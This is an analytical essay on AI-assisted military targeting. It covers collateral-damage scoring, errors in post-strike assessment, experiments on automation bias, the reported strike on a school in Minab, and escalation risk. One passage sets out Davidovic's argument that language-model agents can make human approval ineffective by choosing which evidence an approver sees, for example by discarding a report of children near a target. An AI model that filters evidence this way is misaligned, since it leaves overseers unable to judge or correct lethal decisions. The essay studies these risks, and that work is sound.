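A designer can stop a model from choosing a refugee camp by removing refugee camps from its list of possible targets. Harm to people near a lawful target is harder to exclude. Drinkall's benchmark doesn't measure this harm because it includes no estimated death toll for strikes on military targets.

Armed forces use a collateral damage estimate to forecast the civilian deaths, injuries and damage that a strike would cause. In the simplest version, staff multiply the number of people they expect in each nearby building by the chance that the weapon would kill someone there, then add up the results. A smaller bomb, a different angle or a later hour can change the total.

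Software can use the estimate in more than one way. Suppose the launcher is worth 8 points, and a family lives beside the barn:

| Option | Chance of destroying the launcher | Expected civilian deaths | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb now | 95% | 3 | 7.6 |
| Small bomb now | 80% | 0.5 | 6.4 |
| Wait and strike on the open road | 60% | 0 | 4.8 |

If the software counts only military value, it recommends the large bomb. With a limit of one expected death, it recommends the small bomb. If a penalty of 4 points per expected death replaces the limit, the large bomb scores −4.4, the small bomb 4.4 and the road option 4.8, so the software recommends waiting. With a penalty of 2 points, it recommends the small bomb again.

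With a limit, deaths below it don't affect the software's choice. If the limit were 20, the number Israel reportedly allowed for strikes on low-ranking fighters in October 2023, all three options would pass and the software would choose the large bomb. A penalty avoids this, but somebody has to decide how many points to deduct for each death. Neither method replaces the legal judgement, since even the small bomb could be disproportionate if the launcher had almost no military value.

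As part of civilian-harm mitigation, the wider work of foreseeing and reducing such harm, staff might also propose options such as waiting until a market closes, warning residents or approaching from another direction. The software can compare these options only if somebody has put them on the list. The estimate of civilian harm also depends on who is known to be in the area. If the software counts people by their phone signals, it will miss young children.

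Some argue that AI could reduce civilian harm by recommending better ways to strike. A program can check every option against the no-strike list, compare more weapons and times than a staff can, and notice a family entering the target building while the analyst is looking at another screen. It can also do this at any hour without tiring. All of this is technically plausible, and with the same target and deadline, software that finds a smaller bomb or a safer time to strike would save lives.

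There is little evidence that AI reduces civilian harm in practice. Shabibi found no sign of reduced harm from early Maven tools in Somalia, and the Israeli military claimed improvement but published no figures to support it. The DASH scores don't show a reduction either, because the criteria Henley lists, such as risk, fuel, time and routes, don't explicitly include civilians. Drinkall's results suggest that some models would cause less harm than others, but not that any would cause less than a human staff.

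A convincing test would give the same cases to staffs with and without the software and compare the civilian harm expected from the plans they chose. For real strikes, investigators would need to establish who died, which is harder now that the Pentagon has cut its civilian-harm staff. They would have to count total deaths as well as deaths per strike, because faster software may lead to more strikes.

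### Post-strike assessment and the next recommendation

According to CSIS, the user who ordered a strike in the Maven demonstrations can watch its effects through the platform's sensor feeds. Assessing damage this way is fast, but it can repeat an earlier mistake. If a vision model labelled a farmer's lorry as a launcher, the assessment may record the burning lorry as a destroyed launcher and the strike as a success.

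Assessors can also be wrong about the damage. Suppose a force uses the small bomb on 100 launchers and destroys 80. Its assessors recognise a destroyed launcher 90 per cent of the time, and wrongly report a surviving one as destroyed 30 per cent of the time. They recognise 72 of the wrecks and list the other 8 for another strike, which may come while rescuers or salvage crews are beside them. They also report 6 of the 20 survivors as destroyed, so the force removes those working launchers from its target list.

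The six missing launchers then distort the predictions. If one of them can reach the port but the software lists it as destroyed, the software may treat a missile heading for the port as a false track and give it a low value. It will then recommend firing both interceptors at another missile, as in the example at the start.

A wrong assessment can also distort the figures for how well a weapon works. Suppose staff count some misses as interceptions, so the system rates an interceptor as 90 per cent effective when the true figure is 70. Commanders want no more than a 3 per cent chance that a missile gets through. At 70 per cent effectiveness, they need three interceptors for each missile, which leaves a 2.7 per cent chance. The system recommends two because it calculates a 1 per cent chance, but the real chance is 9 per cent.

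Estimates of civilian harm can drift in the same way. A drone can film a collapsed roof, but not the people underneath it. If staff record "no civilians seen" as "no civilians killed", software that learns from those records will predict fewer deaths when a similar building is next on the list. A strike that would have exceeded the limit then falls within it, and the software recommends the larger bomb.

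## Human approval of machine recommendations

If a machine recommends a larger bomb, an officer still has to approve it before an aircraft drops it. Governments point to this step when they promise that people remain in control, and Pentagon policy calls for human judgment over the use of force. But an officer can approve a strike without checking anything, so requiring approval protects people only if the officer would reject a bad recommendation.

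### What an approver needs

Suppose software recommends that a captain bomb a barn. The captain needs time to consider the recommendation and must be able to see the evidence, including the drone footage and the date of the database entry as well as the software's output, "launcher, 0.9". The captain also has to know how the software fails, for instance that its vision model gets worse in snow, and must be free to refuse. An officer who can approve with one click but has to justify every refusal in writing will probably approve some doubtful strikes. These conditions depend on one another, since an extra hour is little use to a captain who can see only the score.

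A captain may also have to refuse a strike that is accurate and lawful. An article in War on the Rocks explains that in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike and a policy adviser whether they should. The article gives the hypothetical example of an enemy commander who is a lawful target but is in secret ceasefire talks. An approver who sees only a location, a weapon and a casualty estimate can't take the talks into account.

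The share of recommendations that officers reject is a poor measure of how well they check them. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. An overloaded officer who rejects 100 at random will remove about 10 of the wrong ones, so about 90 go through. An officer who examines the evidence might also reject 100, of which 70 are wrong, so only 30 go through. A headquarters could tell the two officers apart by running exercises that include recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many each officer catches.

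### How long a review takes

The 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war average one every 86 seconds, which War on the Rocks treats as the time available for each decision. That would be right if one team had made all the decisions in sequence. If 20 teams worked in parallel, each would handle 50 targets and have about 29 minutes per target.

Planners had prepared many targets before the war, so neither figure measures actual review time. Suppose analysts had already vetted 800 of the 1,000 targets, and each of those needed only a five-minute recheck. The rechecks would take 4,000 of the 28,800 minutes that twenty teams have in a day, leaving 124 minutes for each of the 200 new targets.

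The number of people needed to review targets depends partly on how long a proper review takes. At the 20 seconds per target reported for Lavender, one person could review 1,000 targets in under six hours. At five hours per target, reviewing the same number in a day would require about 208 teams working around the clock.

The average time per case can also overstate how long the final approver has. If all 20 teams send their finished cases to one general, the general has 86 seconds for each and can do little more than trust the teams. An outsider would need logs of when each person opened and approved each file to know how much checking took place.

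### Experiments on following advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Researchers usually study both by asking people a question, showing them advice and counting how often they change their answer.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how often people changed their answers after receiving advice. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by shape and practised five times. They then identified ten more aircraft, each partly hidden, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers they received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random. They could then change their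 answer, and did so 23 per cent of the time.

People with a moderate background in AI followed the AI most readily. Their estimated chance of changing an answer was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

That is plausible, but changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, and these figures combine good changes with bad ones. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people is also probably based on a small group, since only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

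Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people much less information. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked as containing either enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark and had to recall which mark it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

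| | Experiment 1 (135 people, laboratory) | Experiment 2 (423 people, online) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision on killing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, one version looked like a plain machine and gave its opinion in a text box, and people still changed their identification in 65 per cent of disagreements.

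"Overtrust" may be too harsh a word. The participants hadn't been told that the advice was random, and those in the first experiment who deferred to it had been only 49 per cent confident in their own answer. It isn't foolish to defer to an adviser who seems more competent. Participants had unlimited time to think but couldn't see the mark again. An officer who sees only "launcher, 0.9" is in much the same position, while one who can open the drone footage can check the evidence. The results are therefore a better guide to approval when people can't check the evidence than to approval in general. The participants weren't soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task doesn't resemble real military procedures.

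### Cadets and serving officers

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the survey participants in 9.0 per cent.

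Those percentages are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the estimates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. The cadets still did much better, but they missed about one wrong recommendation in 12. Both figures are far below those in the drone experiment. The two tasks differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but one likely reason is that people in the aircraft task could check the advice.

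Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion is much more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and AI advice appeared in 44 per cent of all rounds, so about 519 of the easier rounds would have included it. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include nearly every easier round with AI advice. If the advice was right in about half of those rounds, the cadets "rejected" correct advice almost 90 per cent of the time. That is hard to believe unless many of them had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

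It is also unclear why the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public. Their AI education at West Point may explain this, but they also scored higher in the practice rounds (77 per cent against 52 per cent), and the two surveys took place three years apart. Kahn and colleagues believe training helped but acknowledge they can't prove it.

Better software may lead people to check less. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose software is wrong 10 per cent of the time and an officer catches 70 per cent of its errors. The officer then approves the remaining errors, which make up 3 per cent of all recommendations. Engineers later cut the error rate to 4 per cent, but the officer, who now rarely sees a mistake, pays less attention and catches only 20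 per cent of them. The share of recommendations that are wrong and approved rises to 3.2 per cent.

Advice can also influence judgments of value, where there is no correct answer to check against. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. Each cadet then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in a fictional war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The share who changed was almost the same whether the adviser was a robot or a human. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again.

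The study had no group that answered the question again without advice, so it cannot rule out that some cadets would have changed their minds anyway. Still, the number who changed twice is worrying. If cadets' views on civilian deaths depend this much on the latest recommendation, whoever designs the recommendation has a lot of influence over those views.

Evidence from serving officers is thinner. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges about AI systems with varying features. The officers trusted AI more when it was precise, served non-lethal purposes, remained under some human control and had international oversight. But the survey measured self-reported trust, and an officer who gives cautious answers may still accept a wrong recommendation when tired on duty.

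Fatigue might make that more likely. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested software that points people to possible undersea threats. The software didn't improve detection when participants were alert. When they were tired, they became more confident in their false alarms.

### The Patriot shootdowns and the opposite error

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three people. According to Horowitz and Kahn, the Patriot's automated systems for tracking aircraft and distinguishing friendly ones from enemy missiles had failed. They describe the shootdowns as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

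A Patriot battery can operate with very little human input, which makes it closer to an autonomous weapon than Maven. But its crews, like an officer approving a strike, had very little time to recognise that the machine was wrong. The established practice matters because it came from the organisation. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with whoever wrote the procedures. Training on automation bias would do little for a crew under orders to rely on the machine.

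Rejecting a correct machine assessment can be just as deadly as accepting a wrong one. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Telling operators to trust the machine less might have saved the aircraft shot down in 2003, but it would have been bad advice for the crew of the Vincennes. Both crews needed a way to tell whether the system was right in their particular case.

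### Davidovic's argument about AI agents

In these experiments and shootdowns, people judged a machine's output. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that AI agents can make human judgment ineffective before anyone sees a recommendation. The argument covers agents built on language models and used to combine information from many sources (data fusion) or to direct forces (battle management).

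Davidovic identifies four features that make such agents useful, and they are easy to see in the launcher example. Suppose a commander types "find the launcher before it fires":

- **Initiative:** the agent decides which drone to send, when it has enough evidence and when to ask a person.
- **Interpretation:** it reconciles a drone video with a vague patrol report and an intercepted request for fuel.
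- **Goal-directed behaviour:** it divides the order into smaller tasks and changes their priority when a new radar track appears.
- **Dynamic memory:** it may accept a lower confidence score because tree shade altered a vehicle's colour last time.

Each of these involves a decision that a person would otherwise make. People who have proposed rules for military AI disagree about what human judgment should involve, so Davidovic looks for a minimum requirement they could all accept. She argues that human judgment must be a key part of the explanation for a strike. Data fusion and intelligence analysis largely determine which target a force hits. If an AI agent interprets the data at those stages, its output mostly explains the strike, and the requirement isn't met.

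Davidovic considers three objections. One is that people exercise judgment when they design and test the agent. She replies that the agent's tasks and memory change, which puts the outcome too far from anything its developers intended. Another is that people could supervise the agent as it works. She answers that it processes too much for a person to follow, so the supervisor would need another AI tool and would end up judging whether the agent was working properly rather than whether the barn contained a launcher.

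The objection closest to current practice is that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left out the man's alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the mistake happened mainly because the alibi was missing. On this view, a military officer who approves a strike based on evidence an AI agent selected is in the same position.

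Davidovic's conclusion follows if the agent alone decides what the approver sees. Suppose it discards a report of children near the barn because the source seems unreliable. The captain can't weigh a report they never see, however carefully they study the rest. The fact that commanders have always depended on staff to choose what to show them isn't a good reply to Davidovic, because staff are people and their judgment would still be part of the explanation.

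Davidovic's argument is weaker if the approver can see what the agent left out, as the prosecutor could have by asking for the full police file. The captain's judgment matters again if the captain can search the discarded reports, or if the software must list every report that conflicts with its conclusion. Davidovic argues that a language model would have to interpret even explicit rules about when to consult a person. But she also recommends building parts of the software that no language model interprets, and engineers could use those parts to limit the agent's initiative. So her argument is a good reason to restrict how armed forces build and use these agents, but it doesn't show that human judgment over them is impossible.

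Davidovic's conclusion also applies to fewer systems than her paper's title might suggest. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that criticisms of one kind of military AI often don't apply to another. Davidovic accepts, for example, that human control can reduce the risks of object-recognition software. She also notes that there is no public evidence that Anduril's Lattice, her main example, is built around a language-model agent. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 proposes agents for tasks from campaign planning to carrying out the kill chain, so her argument may soon apply to many more systems.

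Davidovic considers a ban on using these agents for data fusion and battle management but rejects it as unrealistic, because armed forces and companies are already adopting them. She leaves open whether a ban would be right in an ideal world. She wants governments to stop treating human approval as the main safeguard where it can't work, and to put more effort into testing and technical limits.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

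**Displayed uncertainty.** General warnings seem to do little. The robot in the drone experiment introduced itself as fallible, and people still deferred to it most of the time. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser was "extensively tested" as when told it was still in training, while the comparison group hardly responded to the difference. The description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so following it couldn't make anyone more accurate. A confidence score for each case could help if engineers had calibrated it, but a high score on a mislabelled lorry would make the mistake harder to catch.

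Simply raising or lowering trust doesn't solve the problem either. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that dermatologists who trusted an AI system more were better at accepting its correct advice but worse at keeping to their own correct judgments.

If two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of wrong recommendations, and their misses are independent, only 9 per cent get past both. If both read the same summary, they may miss the same ones, and close to 30 per cent could get through. Even a reviewer who works without the software may still be influenced by having used it before. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had worked with a biased AI system kept making its errors after they stopped using it.

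War on the Rocks suggests using a second AI system to challenge each recommendation, but does not test the idea. If both systems relied on the same outdated database, the second would probably repeat the error. It would be safer to give a second person the original evidence and hide the recommendation until they had reached a view. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues gives this some support. It found that the most effective designs encourage users to verify the output independently.

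Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's advice, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI in planning healthy meals, but they didn't test them on decisions to kill. Their own results are a reason for caution, because participants had already given an answer before the robot responded, with no time limit, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. A delay will probably help only if the officer can use it to examine more evidence. It also risks missing a launcher that may leave in half an hour.

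**Training.** The cadets' results are encouraging, but nobody randomly assigned people to the training or tested them before and after it. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short course could backfire, because people with a moderate knowledge of AI were the most willing to follow it. Exercises with planted errors seem more promising, since officers would learn how their own system fails and the organisers could measure how many errors they caught. In some exercises, the officer's first impression should be wrong and the software right, so that officers also practise accepting correct advice.

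Most of these remedies need to be designed into the software. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examined the Pentagon's software acquisition procedure, using an invented targeting programme as a test case. It found extensive general guidance on responsible AI but no fixed step for checking, before a programme moves from planning to execution, that meaningful human oversight will be technically possible. Each programme's managers may therefore decide whether to require that the captain can open the drone footage from the approval screen.

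## How a school in Minab came to be struck

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American cruise missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. Most of the dead were children. Intelligence staff, lawyers and commanders had reportedly reviewed the building and approved it as a military target.

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March. On 20 October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that it was still going on and that the Pentagon would release it "when it's time" (transcribed by Rupar, 2026). For now, nearly everything known about what happened inside the military comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, CNN and other news organisations. Some of them may have wanted to shift the blame, and outsiders can't check their accounts. The building's history is much better established, because reporters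 traced it in satellite images.

### From naval base to school

The school building once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces with its own navy. The New York Times (2026) found that the building was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers nearby disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the separation to 2015 and the entrances to early 2016 at the latest. A play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017.

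The school wasn't a secret either. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it was one of more than 30 schools of the same name set up for families close to the Guard or other state institutions, but that other local children also went there. The children were civilians, including any whose parents were Guard officers. Hegseth alleged in March that Iran was firing missiles from schools. When the Post asked about this, his office only pointed to his earlier remarks.

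### The note that didn't reach the database

The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps the American target database, which lists thousands of sites. Each site has a number and an agency that must keep its entry current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the Minab entry was probably the responsibility of either the Defense Intelligence Agency or the intelligence staff of Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war.

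In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says the tool wasn't linked to the target database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. An American official told the Associated Press that the people who developed targets didn't know the building was a school.

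Senator Tim Kaine, citing public reporting, complained in a letter to Hegseth that staff kept revalidating the school as a military target after the analyst had raised concerns (Kaine, 2026). The Decoder also reports that people reviewed the building several times, using seven-year-old imagery. If that age is right, the images dated from about 2019, when the separate entrances and the play area already existed. Newer images alone might not have saved the school, because reviewers would still have had to compare them with older ones or at least question why a naval facility had a play area.

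Officers are supposed to check old entries against fresh imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In March, investigators still didn't know why nobody had done so properly. Part of the reason may be that Iran's navy had never been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on Iranian missiles and on China and North Korea.

### A thousand targets in a few days

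American planners had been preparing targets for a war with Iran for decades, and a former senior defence official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site wasn't already on a list. Staff added hundreds more locations in the last weeks before the war. It is unclear whether the school was one of these, or what the military thought the building was. One of the Post's sources said it was on the list as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot target in the same area and couldn't say whether the missiles had missed the depot or whether the school had been mistaken for it in the intelligence.

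Bloomberg's investigation, published in September, gives the fullest account of the preparation. The New Indian Express reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that talks with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, which left only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds, also citing Bloomberg, that staff had needed hours to prepare proposed target lists in earlier conflicts and that Maven had cut much of this work to minutes.

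CNN's sources described a more deliberate decision. Three of them said senior officers had received messages warning that the intelligence on Iranian targets was years old and needed rechecking. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes these as alerts within the Pentagon's target-development platform. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports that two sources told CNN commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency".

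How much time this saved depends on how many targets carried an alert, which nobody has disclosed. Suppose there were 600. If each took an hour to check, fifty analysts working 12 hours a day could have finished in one day. At five hours each, they would have needed five days, which a commander with an attack order might not have had. An alert about old data also looks the same for a missile base that hasn't changed in ten years as for one that has become a school, whereas the analyst's note could have shown the difference.

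Several other checks might have caught the mistake:

- **Last-minute review.** Staff normally look over targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti. If something looks odd, they can ask for software that compares old and new images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked.
- **Target vetting.** This optional step tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but nobody has confirmed that Central Command did it.
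- **Civilian-harm mitigation.** Central Command had cut its team for this work from ten people to one, according to Bloomberg's sources, and no member of the team reviewed the site.

Even at full strength, the civilian-harm team might have missed the school if it had relied on its usual reference, the no-strike list of protected places such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date and that cuts had stopped updates to it. But these teams also map where civilians live and gather, and a team that did this in Minab would have had a good chance of noticing a school with painted walls and a business listing.

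Bloomberg's sources said that confidence in the site's military status stayed high at every review. But if the reviewers all relied on the same database entry, their agreement added little evidence beyond the entry itself.

### The morning of the strike

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. It was a school day in Iran, and teachers in Minab started calling parents to come and collect their children. At 10:15, state media announced that schools across the country were closing.

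The exact time of the strike is uncertain. The provincial governor put it around 10:45, but a father, Abdollah Karyanipak, told the Post that he reached the school about 11:20 and was waiting outside when the first missile hit. A satellite image from about 10:30 shows no damage, and videos of smoke over Minab were circulating by noon, so both times are possible. Karyanipak lost two sons, aged seven and eight. The Associated Press reports that another father heard the explosions ten minutes after offering two young relatives a lift home. They had told him their own father was on his way.

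Accounts also differ on the number of missiles. Hindustan Times, relaying Bloomberg, reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, while Just Security describes three strikes. Karyanipak heard three or four large explosions, but some may have been on the base next door. The Associated Press found damage to at least five buildings in the compound but couldn't establish how many weapons hit the school itself.

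The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Munitions experts identified a Tomahawk in a video of the attack on the neighbouring base, and fragments from the site also matched a Tomahawk. The United States is the only country in the war known to have them.

### How many people died

Airwars spent months matching names from public sources and identified 157 of the dead, of whom 123 were children aged 13 or younger. It also counted 26 school staff and five parents, and estimated that 95 to 111 people were injured. Iranian counts are higher and don't agree with one another. *پنتاگون در ساعات اول حمله میناب از نقش آمریکا آگاه بود*, an article in the Iranian daily Kayhan, gives a figure from the Fars news agency, while CNN and The New York Times quote other figures.

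| Who gave the figure | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars, reported by Associated Press | 157 named, at most 168 | 123 named |
| Fars, reported by Kayhan | 168 | About 120 |
| Iranian state media, reported by Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian officials, reported by The New York Times | At least 175 | "Most" |

The figure of 168 children is probably a mistake. Airwars and Fars worked separately and agree on about 120 children. The Fars total, including adults, is 168, so somebody may have repeated it as the number of children. Human Rights Watch (2026) matched several of the names with labels on body bags and caskets, which gives the names some independent support. The Airwars figures are the safest to use, though its researchers couldn't visit Minab and may have missed people.

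### What officials knew afterwards

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg's sources. An official told the Associated Press that the military knew at once that it had struck the area but needed time to confirm that it had hit a school. Within a week, the first two stages of the damage assessment pointed to American forces, Cohen reports.

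President Trump nevertheless told reporters on 7 March that the strike "was done by Iran". Lowell's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* traces this claim to an early intelligence assessment that the missile might be Iranian, which analysts dismissed almost immediately. On 19 May Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that preliminary findings had "correlated" the strike with American forces. In late June Trump still said, "I don't think it was us."

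Damage assessment usually has a third stage, in which analysts review all the imagery and other intelligence. CNN's sources said that commanders hadn't ordered it by early July, and that Central Command had restricted access to what investigators learned in their interviews. An American official replied that the inquiry, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage. That may justify not running both, but officers still choosing targets in Iran could have used the findings in March or April.

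The investigator submitted a report to Central Command in April. Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold it until after the November midterms at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times). A Pentagon official would say only that the investigation was continuing. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and give details.

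### The rival explanations

Four explanations have appeared in the press:

| Source | What went wrong | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Former officials and others who spoke to Albergotti | Analysts missed the school or failed to enter it in the database | None, and it might have caught the error |
| Officials in the inquiry who spoke to Bloomberg | Old intelligence, too little time and staff cuts | Some staff relied on Maven to spot outdated or inconsistent intelligence |
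| Sources who spoke to CNN | Commanders bypassed warnings to recheck old intelligence | None mentioned |
| Palantir | Its software was not at fault on any available evidence | The company says that finding faults in the intelligence is not its responsibility |

The first two explanations are compatible. The mistake began in the database, as Albergotti's sources say, and may have survived because people expected Maven to find such mistakes. The New York Times reported in March that investigators had examined AI as a possible cause and thought it unlikely. That is consistent with Bloomberg's later account of "over-reliance", because the software may have processed the entry as designed while staff assumed that it was also checking the entry.

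CNN's account is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's. If people were being alerted to recheck the data, it is unclear why anyone would expect Maven to find the problem. Senior commanders may have dismissed the alerts, and staff further down never saw them or took the dismissal to mean that the data were sound. The alerts may also have appeared in a different program. Only the full report could resolve the discrepancy.

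Palantir's denial can still be true. The Defense Intelligence Agency, not Palantir, maintains the data, and nobody has produced evidence of a software fault. But Bloomberg's sources were criticising how people used Maven. If officers believed that it checked for old intelligence, somebody had either told them so or failed to correct them. That could have been Palantir, Central Command's trainers or the officers' own superiors.

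The explanations conflict on how much AI would have helped. Albergotti writes that AI would be unlikely to make this error because it can take in more imagery and public information than people. A comparison of old and new images probably would have shown the walls and entrances. But by his own account, reviewers request that comparison after they notice an anomaly, and nobody had noticed one at Minab. The check would have helped only if it had run automatically on every target.

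The stronger claim that AI put the school on a target list has less support. Klare says a preliminary Central Command assessment found that the site was on a list generated by AI without proper human supervision. The New York Times, describing the same stage of the inquiry, traces the error to the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose coding already labelled the school as military. The Post reports that Maven suggested and ranked targets for the campaign, so it may well have handled this one, but no public evidence establishes that it proposed the school.

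### Which failures needed AI

The outdated entry had a precedent. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had wrongly identified the building as a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were overstretched, an explanation that could almost apply to Minab.

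The isolated note also had nothing to do with AI. Maven exists largely to join databases, which should prevent this kind of failure, but the connection needed here was missing. Commanders could have ignored warnings about old data with any software, and cutting the civilian-harm team was a staffing decision.

The time pressure came from the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming opening attack and from the collapse of the talks, which set the date. But the order was practical partly because Maven let staff prepare so many targets so quickly. If CSIS is right that the first day's total was ten times what had been possible before, an older headquarters would have struck about 100 targets that day. A building on a local naval base might still have been among them, since Trump had made Iran's navy a priority. If it had been left for the second day, the missiles would probably have hit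 an empty school, because Iran had closed its schools by then.

Only the misplaced reliance on Maven clearly required AI. Without such software, staff could still have assumed that another office had checked the entry, as the planners did in 1999. But they could have called that office to ask. It is much harder to find out what a program has not checked, unless its designers made it show this.

### What Palantir changed afterwards

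After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target. One anonymous source familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the functions search for facts that would disqualify a target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, and that they had already found some anomalies. The source gave no figures for how many anomalies were real or how many bad entries the functions missed.

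The idea is sound, and even a mediocre tool can save time. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 targets are civilian sites, and that the tool flags 4 of them along with 10 per cent of the other targets, or about 100. If each recheck takes an hour, staff would spend about 104 hours rechecking the flagged targets instead of 1,000 hours rechecking them all. But the tool would miss the fifth civilian site, and staff may assume that a target is safe to strike because it wasn't flagged. In that case the new functions would encourage the same reliance that Bloomberg's sources blamed for Minab.

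The tool's findings also depend on the data it can search. If it had access only to the target database, it would have found the same wrong label as everyone else. With access to the 2019 note as well, it could have flagged the conflict. Some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing target data with public services such as Google Maps, which might have worked here because the school operated openly.

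According to CNN's sources, the Pentagon's platform was already flagging the data as old, but a flag is useful only if somebody has to deal with it. A stricter design would keep a target off the strike list until a named officer had cleared the warning and recorded the reason.

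## Escalation between states

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and it can happen unintentionally. The United States was already attacking Iran when US missiles hit the school in Minab, but a similar mistake could start a war between countries at peace or bring a third country into an existing war.

### How software can make a crisis worse

The most direct danger is a false warning of attack. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had in fact set off the sensors. Because the alarm concerned missiles already in flight, ground radar could disprove it within minutes. If software instead predicts that a brigade will attack on Thursday,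 nobody can disprove the prediction before then.

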